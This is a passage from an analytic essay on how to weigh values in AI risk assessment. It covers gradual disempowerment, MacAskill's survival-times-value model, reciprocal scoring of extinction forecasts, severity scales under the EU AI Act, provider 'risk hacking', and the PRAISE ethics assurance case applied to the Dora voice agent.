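Kulveit and colleagues start from why economies, governments and cultures serve people. People vote and choose what to buy, which gives them some direct control. These systems also depend on people, since companies need workers and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Once AI can do that work, a government funded by taxes on automated industry has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. These losses of influence can also reinforce each other. A company with no employees to answer to could spend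 its profits lobbying for laws that make it harder for people to regain influence.

They conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and they count humanity's permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. Much of their argument is about the consequences of losing influence. People whom institutions no longer need have little protection if those institutions stop serving them, and some could end up unable to meet their basic needs. Anyone who cares about food and shelter can accept this argument, whatever they think of self-rule.

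The case is harder to judge if people stay rich and safe but have no say. The argument from consequences is then much weaker, and the judgment depends on how much influence matters for its own sake. Growiec and Prettner, in their model of growth and extinction, counted a takeover by AI that shares human goals as a benefit. Part of the disagreement is factual, because Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions run by AI would keep serving people. The disagreement about the value of influence would remain even if everyone knew that these institutions would keep serving people.

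A factual objection is that AI advisers that faithfully served their users could warn them early and help them organise. That might work if enough people listened. But a company that took such advice and held back from automation could lose business to a competitor that automated, so good advice alone may not stop the process.

### Survival multiplied by value

A forecaster can also give the value judgement a number of its own. William MacAskill, a philosopher, does this in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that he and Fin Moorhouse wrote for the research organisation Forethought in 2025. The basic model is:

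expected value of the future = P(survival) × V

V is how good the future would be, on average, if humanity survives. It runs from 0, for a future no better than extinction, to 1, for the best future people could realistically achieve. MacAskill defines "survival" as avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, so even the first term, survival, depends partly on a value judgment. V describes the whole future, whereas a quality weight in a QALY model describes a year of one person's life.

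MacAskill illustrates the model with an 80 per cent chance of survival and a V of 0.1, which give an expected value of 0.08.

| Change | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | – |
| Survival becomes certain | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| The future, given survival, becomes as good as possible | 0.80 | 0.72 |

On these numbers, the shortfall in how good the future is matters 36 times as much as the risk of not surviving. MacAskill uses this to argue that people who worry about the long-term future have focused too much on avoiding extinction and AI takeover.

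The argument depends mostly on the guess of 0.1. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend low values of V in the essay *No Easy Eutopia*, arguing that a future could look wonderful to the people in it and still lose most of its possible value through one serious mistake. The mistake might be, for example, mistreating vast numbers of digital minds, using the resources of space badly, or relying on a wrong idea of what makes a life go well. If such flaws are independent and each removes a share of the total value, their effects multiply.

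As an illustration that is not from the paper, suppose there are five such issues and a civilisation handles each of them 70 per cent as well as it could. If the five scores multiply, V is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If V is their average, it is 0.7. Whether the civilisation counts as a near-failure or a fair success therefore depends on whether a mistake on one issue spoils what went well on the others. That is a question about value, which observing the civilisation would not answer.

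The chance of a good future also depends on whether the results on each issue are independent. Suppose a civilisation has a 70 per cent chance of getting each of the five issues completely right, and otherwise gets it so wrong that the future is worthless. If the results are independent, the chance of getting all five right is about 17 per cent. If they all depend on whether people reason carefully and listen to each other, the chance could be close to 70 per cent.

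MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves consider a reply based on this in *Convergence and Compromise*. With AI to help them think, people might come to agree about what is good. Those who still disagreed could trade, since someone who wants to preserve Earth as it is may not mind what others do in distant galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreement and trade could help a great deal but doubt that they would be enough, because a small group might hold all the power, or some people might try to extract concessions by threatening to create things that others find terrible.

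A second reply is that value may have diminishing returns. Someone who thinks that a few billion free and happy people are already most of what matters might set V at 0.9 instead of 0.1. Ensuring survival would then add 0.18 and perfecting the future only 0.08, so MacAskill's priority would reverse without any change in the forecasts of events.

People may also doubt that anyone alive today can influence what later generations value. MacAskill answers that advanced AI could allow a constitution, or a ruler's preferences, to last for an extremely long time, so choices made this century might persist. Still, the ratio of 36 compares the size of two problems, not how easy they are to solve. A government might know how to secure its DNA laboratories long before it knows how to improve the moral views of later generations.

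### Scoring questions that nobody can settle

No judge will ever observe V, and nobody will be left to pay out on a correct forecast of extinction, so resolution criteria don't help in either case. Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for such questions in 2021. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into groups and scores each person on how well they predict another group's median answer. One simple version is the Brier score with that median, *m*, in place of the outcome:

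penalty = (*p* − *m*)²

If the other group's median is 3 per cent, a forecaster whose answer *p* is 12 per cent gets a penalty of 0.0081, compared with 0.0001 for an answer of 4 per cent. Forecasters can't confer across groups, so their best strategy is meant to be working out the truth and expecting careful forecasters in the other group to do the same.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is otherwise critical of such forecasts but accepts that reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. It points out that the method assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what the others will say. Both assumptions are doubtful for extinction, because forecasters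 have little evidence to study and can guess each other's answers from the published medians of the 2022 tournament.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment. Kauk cautions that the answers are not independent judgements and probably echo the models' training data, including published polls of experts. A model that had memorised those polls could do very well under reciprocal scoring by copying them, without any insight into the risk.

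When a question depends on values, the method also rewards forecasters for replacing their own values with the other group's. Suppose Anna is asked for the chance that AI causes an extremely bad outcome. Her own answer is 35 per cent, but she expects the other group to consist mostly of people like Ben, so to earn a good score she should answer 5. Deferring to a skilled group may bring her closer to the truth on a factual question, but skill at forecasting elections gives the group no special authority over how much self-rule matters. A close match between groups would show that forecasters could predict one another, and perhaps that they shared a culture.

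People can also misread the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as a plain probability, then corrected its report after criticism, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 23 per cent of the panel to misjudge it, could have given the same answer as one who saw a real chance of rapid progress.

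### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of existential catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate that of an asteroid strike from physics and past smaller impacts. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases, and there is no reliable theory for predicting it, so in their view the forecasts are guesses.

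Forecasters' answers vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent, and the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38 per cent, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. The wording of a question also affects the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that two ways of asking researchers when machines could do all human work gave median dates more than 69 years apart.

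A good track record would not show which forecaster to believe, because someone who greatly exaggerates tiny risks could keep one for a whole career. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never answers below 1 per cent. If the two answered different questions, telling them apart by Brier score would take about a trillion forecasts. If they answered the same questions, it would take roughly 100,000, by a calculation that is not in the essay, but no forecaster answers that many.

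Their objection is partly moral. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and a number that nobody can explain is not a reason. Their example is limits on releasing AI models openly, which would burden people who may reasonably reject the forecast. They don't object to using such forecasts in academic work or private decisions.

One reply is that governments can't avoid the judgement by ignoring the numbers. A minister who allows a release also acts on a belief that the risk is small enough, and she exposes people to that risk who may reasonably reject her belief. If she has to justify restricting a release, she should also have to justify allowing one that could kill people. This reply answers part of the moral objection, but it doesn't make any particular estimate more reliable.

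Unreliable numbers can still be useful if the decision is the same across their range, which is the test for a nuisance parameter. With 8 billion people alive, an extinction risk of 0.38 per cent amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and a risk of 0.01 per cent to 800,000. Requiring developers to report dangerous incidents might be worthwhile at both levels. A permanent ban on open models might be justified at 12 per cent but not at 0.01 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection holds for the ban, because that policy depends on the part of the estimate that nobody can defend.

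Their evidence on the spread concerns extinction, which has a fairly clear meaning. Answers about "extremely bad" outcomes or lost potential also depend on the respondents' values. Better evidence about AI could in principle bring the factual estimates together, but Anna and Ben already agree on every fact in the example and still give answers 30 percentage points apart.

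## Rating harms to rights on severity scales

The labels that AI Impacts gave its respondents, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", form an ordinal scale, which ranks the steps but doesn't measure the distances between them. Lawyers and risk analysts use similar scales for harms to rights. An analyst can rank a wrongful arrest as worse than an unwanted advertisement without saying how many advertisements would be as bad as one arrest. She can therefore include rights in the analysis without putting a price on them. But she often can't use a ranking alone to compare a severe but unlikely harm with a mild but common one.

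### Rights in the EU's definition of risk

Article 3(2) of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The definition comes from engineering, but the Act applies it to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Those rights include human dignity, free expression, non-discrimination and a fair trial. The Act also mentions risks to democracy and the rule of law. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) ask how a definition that seems to require numbers can cover such harms.

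A company's duties under the EU AI Act depend on how risky its system is. The Act bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems and leaves most others alone. Annex III lists many of the high-risk uses, such as helping judges interpret the law. A provider whose system is on the list can still avoid the requirements by concluding that the system poses no significant risk. Yet the European Commission has not published a method for calculating risk, according to Gasiola and colleagues.

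The Commission ran into the same problem when it assessed the likely effects of the Act. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts the cost of complying at between €100 million and €500 million by 2025. It describes the benefit to rights only in words, saying that the Act would "significantly mitigate" the risks to them. An opinion by the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence*, includes a table from the draft assessment that lists fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights as "Not quantifiable".

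The Commission compared its options on an ordinal scale that ran from no better than the existing situation to much better. It rated binding rules for high-risk systems as "more effective" at protecting people, and the same rules for all AI systems as "much more effective". The wider rules would have cost about €3 billion, and the Commission rejected them because it expected little or no extra benefit.

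Choosing the narrower rules may have been sensible, since the systems they left out were the less risky ones. But the ratings do not support that choice, because they do not show how much better "much more effective" is than "more effective". The Commission in effect judged the extra protection of rights, which the assessment had not quantified, to be worth less than the €2.5 billion or more it would have cost.

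### Why severity is hard to measure

Gasiola and colleagues give three reasons why harm to a right is hard to measure, one of which is that some harms are intangible. A woman whose employer secretly reads her messages may lose no money, but she loses control over part of her life and may become afraid to speak freely.

Severity also depends on who is judging it. A house has a market price, but it may be worth much more to the family that has lived there for 50 years. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) proposes considering people's own perceptions alongside objective measures and actual effects.

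Finally, harms can be hard to trace. A tool that scores job applications may affect millions of people, and someone would have to find out what happened to the rejected applicants afterward.

An analyst who solved all three problems would still need a unit for measuring harm. Money suits damage to property, but not damage to free expression or the rule of law. Courts do sometimes award money when a right is violated. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent abroad. At that rate, the harm from a hospital exposing 40,000 patient records would be €16 million. But the award compensated one person for one transfer of data, and a leaked diagnosis could be much worse. Paying compensation also doesn't make a violation lawful, so a hospital that set aside €16 million would still have no right to publish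 its records.

Gasiola and colleagues therefore suggest rating severity on an ordinal scale. They argue that courts already produce rankings, such as when a court decides that protecting personal data outweighs a company's freedom to do business. A researcher who studied enough decisions could work out how much weight judges give to each right.

This idea is limited because courts rule on particular facts. A court might rule against a company that sells its customers' medical files and for a shop that keeps its customers' addresses for deliveries. Those rulings are consistent, but they don't show which of the two rights ranks higher in general. They could at most help to rank particular intrusions like these.

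### Expected risk and severity first

Once an analyst has rated severity, she has to combine it with probability. If she multiplies the two, as usual, and adds up the results for every harm the system might cause, she gets the expected risk:

expected risk = Σ P(*E*) × *s*(*E*)

Here *E* is a possible harmful event, P(*E*) is its probability and *s*(*E*) is its severity. Gasiola and colleagues point out that under this method, an extremely severe harm can come out as a minimal risk if it is unlikely enough.

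They favour having a regulator first set a minimum severity, then estimate probabilities only for the systems that reach it. Starting with probability would produce a different list of high-risk systems.

Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100, and a system counts as high-risk if its expected risk is above 1. A severity-first regulator examines only systems with a severity of at least 50, and a probability-first regulator examines only those with a probability of at least 10 per cent. The systems and scores in this table are invented.

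| System | Severity | Probability | Expected risk | Expected risk alone | Severity first | Probability first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare-fraud detector | 80 | 2 per cent | 1.6 | High-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Social media feed | 3 | 50 per cent | 1.5 | High-risk | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Sentencing adviser for judges | 90 | 0.5 per cent | 0.45 | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |

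The sentencing adviser has the highest severity but escapes under all three rules. A regulator would have to act on severity alone to catch it. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act does this for some of the worst harms. For example, it bans the police, with some exceptions, from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, regardless of how likely harm is. Annex III likewise lists uses with severe effects, and a provider can argue only afterwards that harm is improbable in its case. Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act implies a severity-first approach.

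Other parts of the Act fit this reading less well. The ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so probability is part of the test. Purpose also matters, because an employer may use AI to detect workers' emotions for medical or safety reasons but not for others, even though the intrusion may be just as great.

Gasiola and colleagues explain such exceptions by describing the Act as a balance in two steps. Legislators first weigh the potential harm to rights against the purpose of the system, then weigh the remaining risk against the burden of regulating it. This account brings back the problem of finding a common unit. An official may rate a loss of privacy as "serious" and the cost of complying as "moderate", but she can't conclude that the loss of privacy outweighs the cost, because the labels come from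 different scales.

### Risk hacking

Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" when a provider picks the interpretation of risk that puts its system in a lower class. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms a user in one conversation in a million, and people have 10 million conversations with it each year. The probability of serious harm is 0.0001 per cent per conversation, but the probability of at least one such harm during the year is over 99.99 per cent. Both figures are correct, and the Act does not specify which one counts, so a provider could choose the lower one without lying.

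A provider can also benefit from collecting little data. If it tests a system 300 times and sees no harm, it can report the observed frequency, zero, as the probability of harm, which makes the risk zero however severe the harm. At 95 per cent confidence, though, the true rate could be as high as about 1 per cent. After only 30 tests it could be as high as about 10 per cent, and the provider could still report zero.

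Looking at severity first doesn't prevent risk hacking and may create another opportunity for it. A social media company could rate the effect of each post on a teenager's mental health as trivial, so its feed would never reach the minimum severity, even though seeing 200 such posts a day might cause serious harm. A severity-first regulator would have to decide whether to rate the effect of one post, the effect on one user over a year, or the effect on all users together.

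Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would let a reviewer see whether a system's class depended on the choice of interpretation. But somebody would still have to decide which estimate determines the class, and if the provider decides, the incentive for risk hacking remains. Gasiola and colleagues describe how risk hacking could happen but do not document any cases.

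### Objections to measuring rights

In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) examined the draft Act and doubted that risks to rights should be quantified in this way. One of their main objections is that quantifying a risk can hide a choice between competing interpretations of the right.

Engineers can measure privacy, for example, as k-anonymity, which requires every record in a data set to look the same as at least *k* − 1 others. This treats privacy as anonymity, but German constitutional law also protects people's freedom to develop their own identity and to act without worrying about who is collecting their data. A lender's data could meet a strict anonymity standard while its customers avoided visiting a debt adviser's website for fear of lowering their credit scores.

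The right measure also depends on the setting. Doctors usually try hardest to avoid missing an illness, while criminal courts try hardest to avoid convicting an innocent person. An error rate that suits one would be wrong for the other, so using a single fairness measure for all AI systems would impose one idea of justice on very different institutions.

Orwat and colleagues also worry that a pass mark makes it seem acceptable to violate a right up to a certain percentage. If a hiring tool may treat 2 per cent of applicants unfairly, it can discriminate against 1,000 people out of 50,000 and still meet the standard. The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, whose 2022 article Gasiola and colleagues cite, likewise see fundamental rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. On this view, a company crosses the boundary even if it violates only a few people's rights.

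The objection is strongest for dignity. Orwat and colleagues think dignity requires judging people as individuals, not by numbers. They cite a Finnish case in which a tribunal criticised a lender for judging a man's creditworthiness from statistics about other people. They also argue that nobody should balance dignity against other rights.

However, Gasiola and colleagues accept that courts may strike a balance for many other rights, provided that any limit has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, is necessary and proportionate, and leaves the essence of the right intact. A judge can't decide whether an intrusion is proportionate without some view of how serious it is, and they cite rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that support this. The objections are therefore strong against a single privacy or fairness score, but weaker against a reasoned judgement that one intrusion is worse than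 another.

Orwat and colleagues would still object to providers making the judgement. Courts and legislatures normally weigh rights against each other, but the draft Act left many of these choices to providers, which also hold most of the relevant data. Orwat and colleagues describe an alternative in which the same protective rules apply to every system, whatever its risk. Gasiola and colleagues reply that if regulators do not treat all systems alike, they need some way to sort them. Legislators chose not to apply the same rules to everyone, largely to save money, so officials need a ranking.

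### From a questionnaire to a risk level

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk AI to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. These include public bodies, private companies that deliver public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring, according to *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report by the Spanish consumer federation CECU. The requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 The National Law Review reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

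The Italian legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero has developed one method for these assessments. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, proposes the main elements of a template. His method runs as follows:

1. The assessors use a questionnaire to describe the system, the people it affects and the rights at stake.
2. For each right, they rate likelihood by combining the probability of harm with how many of the affected people it could reach.
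3. They rate severity by combining the gravity of the harm with the effort it would take to overcome or reverse it.
4. They look up the two ratings in a table, which gives a risk level for that right, from low to very high.
5. They choose measures to reduce the risk, then rate it again.

Suppose a city wants AI to select childcare benefit claims for fraud investigations. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) recounts how a system of this kind in the Netherlands wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters, which cost them money and subjected them to unequal treatment.

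The city's assessors might rate the likelihood of discrimination as high. They might rate its severity as very high, because a family that has to repay years of benefits could need a long court case to get the money back. If their table gives that combination a risk of "very high", the city has to act. It could have an official review every claim the system selects, which might reduce the likelihood to medium and the risk to high. The severity would stay the same, because a family the official wrongly accused would suffer as much as before.

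Each right gets its own risk level. Mantelero does not combine the levels into a total, because a low risk to privacy can't make up for a high risk of discrimination. An average could also hide a serious problem. The table still requires value judgments, since somebody has to decide whether a very severe but unlikely harm counts as a medium or a high risk. In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues (2025) also combine a questionnaire with a matrix, and they try the method on a use case called LoanLens.

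The organisation that wants to use the system usually fills in the ratings itself. A city that has already paid for its fraud detector has a reason to rate the likelihood of discrimination as medium from the start. Mantelero (2025) criticises the Act for relying primarily on risk instead of centring on principles designed for AI, which suggests that he does not think a good template is enough.

### Severity in powers of ten

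Risk engineers can make the steps of a scale more exact through probabilistic risk assessment, in which they trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. The method gained prominence during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the probability of damage to a reactor core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies it to general-purpose AI.

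The assessors start with an aspect of the system, such as a capability, an area of knowledge or access to a tool. They trace how it could cause harm and how that harm could spread through society. They also work backwards from possible harms to the aspects that could produce them. For example, a model that writes persuasively and can send email might flood a public consultation until officials stop reading the emails, and the public would lose some of its influence.

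An assessor could estimate each link in that chain. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that someone misuses the model in this way during a year, a 20 per cent chance that the letters then get past the filters, and a 10 per cent chance that officials then stop reading:

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006

The probability is 0.6 per cent a year. Since each estimate is rough, Wisakanto and colleagues favour broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, over precise figures. This result would fall in a band from 0.1 to 1 per cent. They would also rate severity in bands, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each rating.

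Bands this broad leave a lot of uncertainty. If a harm would kill between 100 and 1,000 people and has a 0.1 to 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected toll is between 0.1 and 10 deaths a year. But broad bands also make agreement easier, because two people who disagree by a factor of three about how bad a harm is may still put it in the same band.

Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to consider both direct harms and harms to society, and they combine the results in a report card. This requires a common scale for deaths and for psychological, social and institutional harm. An assessor who puts lasting damage to a country's courts in the band for 100 to 1,000 deaths has judged it to be as bad as that many deaths, which sets a loose exchange rate between the two. Unlike a threshold in deaths and dollars, her rating gives the damage to the courts some weight, and a reviewer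 can challenge it and ask her to explain it.

### When multiplying scores reverses the order

Many risk assessors number the steps of each scale and then multiply severity by likelihood. This can put harms in the wrong order. Suppose harm A is severe but rare, and harm B is milder but more common:

| Harm | Severity | Likelihood | Scores multiplied | Scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
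| B | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Multiplying puts B first, and adding puts A first. The correct method depends on what the numbers stand for. If they are amounts, so that a severity of 5 is five times as bad as a severity of 1, multiplying is correct. If each step is ten times the one before, a score of 5 stands for 10⁵, and the risks are:

A: 10⁵ × 10¹ = 10⁶

B: 10² × 10³ = 10⁵

A is then ten times as great a risk as B. Adding the scores ranks them correctly because multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents. An assessor who multiplied the scores would rank B first and might spend the budget on the smaller risk.

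The steps may also be uneven between the two scales. If each step in severity makes a harm *s* times as bad, and each step in likelihood makes it *k* times as likely, A is the greater risk if:

*s*⁵ × *k* > *s*² × *k*³

*s*³ > *k*²

Suppose the likelihood steps are powers of ten, so *k* is 10. A is then the greater risk if *s* is above about 4.6.

| How much worse each severity step is | A's risk compared with B's | Greater risk |
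|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.08 times | B |
| 3 times | 0.27 times | B |
| 5 times | 1.25 times | A |
| 10 times | 10 times | A |

For deaths, an analyst can set *s* by deciding how many deaths belong in each band. For a loss of dignity or the denial of a fair trial, nobody has established how much worse a "very serious" violation is than a "serious" one. So *s* is also an unquantified value, and the test for a nuisance parameter applies to it. If *s* could plausibly be anything from 2 to 10, the analyst can't say whether A or B is the greater risk, but if every plausible value is above 5, she can rank A first without knowing the exact figure.

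Some comparisons don't depend on *s*. Harm C, with a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 3, is a greater risk than A, which is as severe but less likely, and than B, which is as likely but less severe. An ordinal scale is enough to rank C first, but not to rank A against B.

Vei and colleagues try to avoid the problem by ranking types of AI harm without putting numbers on the gaps between them. They base the ranking on how severe people judged past incidents to be, and find that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention. They argue that a ranking is more reliable than exact scores because even the curators of a public database of AI incidents often disagree about how severe an incident was.

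Vei and colleagues condense the ratings for each type of harm into a single figure. They report that, on the same ordinal data, this figure is a linear transformation of the Criticality Index, a cybersecurity measure that averages the ranks of incidents. An average treats the steps between severity levels as equal. If all incidents of one type are at level 3 and those of another type are split evenly between levels 1 and 5, both types average 3, but the second could be far worse if level 5 includes deaths. Vei and colleagues found that their rankings stayed stable when they added errors to the ratings and changed the order of severity, but neither check tests the assumption of equal steps.

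An analyst could ask the people affected how many violations at one level would be as bad as one at the next. Their answers would give her a range for *s*, and perhaps a way to choose between A and B. But anyone who gives a number accepts that enough minor violations can add up to a grave one, which people who see rights as boundaries may deny.

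## Arguing for autonomy and fairness in an assurance case

A developer can state a value as a claim, such as "this tool treats patients fairly", and support it with reasons and evidence, without giving the value a number or a rank. An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but it can be about any property, such as ethical acceptability, not just safety.

### From a measure of fairness to a claim

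*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) discusses COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Others replied that the tool was fair because a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for defendants of any race. The company that made COMPAS has not published its reasons for preferring one measure to the other. In an assurance case, the company would have to write down those reasons, and critics could respond to them.

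A developer can also satisfy a measure without making anything much fairer. If a hiring tool discriminates against women, its developer could require it to pick one woman for every man. The numbers would then be equal, but the tool would still judge women by the same biased standard.

Kaas and colleagues sketch a fairness case for a tool that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. The claim that the tool is fair rests on the claim that it does not discriminate against patients, which in turn rests on a more specific claim about marginalised groups. Error rates can support some of these claims. Others are about what people did, such as the claim that a suitably diverse team planned the project, and meeting minutes could support those.

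This wider scope matters because the tool's developers used only 42,000 of the 476,000 patient records they had. Error rates within those 42,000 records cannot show whether the selection left out people who rarely see a doctor, but a reviewer who sees the whole argument could ask about this.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation in the 1990s to draw such arguments. A goal is a claim, and a strategy explains how lower-level goals support a higher one. Context defines the terms, and a solution refers to a piece of evidence. Authors can divide a long argument into modules and mark any claim they have not yet supported.

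The notation draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday argument, in which new evidence can overturn a conclusion even when the reasons for it were good. The notation can't show whether the reasons are good, but it does let readers see when nothing has been written under a claim such as "the system respects people's autonomy".

### The PRAISE pattern

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2023), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the notation for a reusable template called PRAISE. Its principles come from medical ethics:

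- Top claim: for its intended purpose and in its intended setting, the use of the system will be ethically acceptable.
  - Justice: the distribution of benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy is equitable across all affected groups.
    - Benefit: the system benefits the groups that the authors of the case have identified.
    - Harm: the system does not cause unjustified harm.
    - Human autonomy: the system does not unduly limit people's control over their own lives.

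A further argument, about transparency, supports all of these by showing that people can get the information they need to judge them.

Porter and colleagues call a decision to deploy a system "ethically acceptable" if the people affected "could not reasonably reject" it. The idea comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. An objection is reasonable if the person making it could justify it to others who are also looking for an arrangement that everyone can accept. A vote would not settle whether a decision meets this standard, because anyone can object to anything.

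Each of the three lower arguments produces a matrix, a table of groups and effects. For benefits, the assessors record the kind, likelihood and importance to each group. For harms, they record the kind, likelihood and severity, so a case in words may still contain ordinal ratings. For autonomy, they ask whether the system manipulates or deceives people, and whether it acts on considerations those people would endorse. They also ask whether people can give informed consent and whether they can physically stop the system.

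### A robo-taxi service

Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary service of driverless taxis, which carry passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. They describe likely entries for the matrices in prose. Arranged by group, some of them are:

| Group | Benefits | Risks | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, stress, loss of privacy | The car might stop at night to pick up strangers, such as a drunken stag party |
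| Pedestrians and residents | Safer vehicles, cleaner air | Injury, filming by the car's cameras, bias if the training data underrepresent them | The cars might push them into changing their daily habits |
| Human taxi drivers | None listed | Loss of work | None specified |

The assessors then look for combinations that no trade-off can justify. No group may bear only risk. A group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must receive compensation, and nobody's autonomy may be unduly limited. If the operator can't remove such a combination, Porter and colleagues assume that deploying the service would be unacceptable. The taxi drivers' row fails this check, so the operator has to offer the drivers something.

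Next, the assessors ask whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. For example, it might be useless to some disabled passengers, or poorer residents might have to travel further to find an affordable ride.

Specialists and the affected groups, or their representatives, then discuss whatever remains after these checks. They use reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. They move back and forth between their intuitions about the case, ethical principles and practical facts, adjusting the plan until everyone can accept it without an unpalatable compromise. In the example, they might agree that the council will publish air-quality data and reconsider the service if pollution exceeds an agreed level. They might also require "adequate compensation" for the drivers, such as retraining.

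What counts as "adequate" is a matter of judgement. Suppose 200 drivers will lose their jobs, the operator offers six months of retraining, and the drivers want two years' pay. The matrices list the drivers' loss and the passengers' convenience, but don't show how much of one would make up for the other. The participants have to discuss whether a driver who turns down the retraining is being unreasonable, and decide. Porter and colleagues worry that the most powerful participants would dominate the discussion, and recommend that an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep it focused on what everyone could accept.

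### Dora, a voice agent that calls patients

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) was the first attempt to apply PRAISE to a real system, an AI voice agent called Dora. Dora telephones patients for routine conversations, such as a check-up after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Twelve trusts in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had commissioned it. In a review of 1,015 consecutive calls, patients completed 742, and 60 per cent of those patients no longer needed an appointment with a clinician.

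The six people who wrote the paper applied the template over four workshops. Three worked at the University of York, where PRAISE originated, and three at Ufonia, the company that makes Dora. They planned to bring in patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators later.

They found good evidence that Dora was convenient for patients. In one cataract service, the average wait for a follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three to four. Patients who couldn't use Dora, such as those who did not speak English, might still benefit from the time it freed for clinicians, but they might also get worse care than everyone else.

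The less expected findings concerned clinicians. Dora might relieve them of repetitive calls, or it might leave them with only difficult cases and wear them out faster. Trainees could lose the practice that routine calls give them. Hospitals decide whether to use Dora, so individual clinicians have little chance to refuse it, yet they might take the blame if its advice was wrong. Kaas and colleagues suggest that hospitals clarify who is responsible and that patients be able to choose a call from a person.

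The hardest question was what counts as an "undue" limit on autonomy. NHS clinicians already follow many procedures they did not choose, so perhaps Dora takes away nothing unusual. Kaas and colleagues left the question open, but they needed an answer to apply the template, so they assumed the limits were not undue. On that assumption, they found no clearly unacceptable combination of risks and benefits. If ordinary practice is the baseline, though, a new system passes more easily where people already have less say. The check for entrenched inequality offers some protection against this, and it did draw attention to the clinicians.

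Some trade-offs were hard to settle. For example, a clinician who could step into every conversation would have more control, but Dora could then no longer call 80 patients at once. Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that such effects cannot be measured on a common scale and leave the problem for future work.

Porter and colleagues named three early signs that PRAISE works: people can apply it in practice, it helps them find issues they would otherwise miss, and it leads to changes that make a system's effects fairer. The Dora study gives some support for the first two. But it had no comparison group, so another method might have revealed the same concerns about clinicians. The changes it produced were still suggestions, and three of the six people judging the template had helped to develop it.

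Later evidence is sparse. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, the York centre that developed the template, listed only the Dora study as an evaluation on its web page *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* in August 2026. Researchers have developed related methods. The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* covers tools such as wellness apps, and *E-LENS* (2025) starts from users' requirements. These show that the idea has spread, but not that it improves decisions.

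### How the BIG argument connects ethics to engineering

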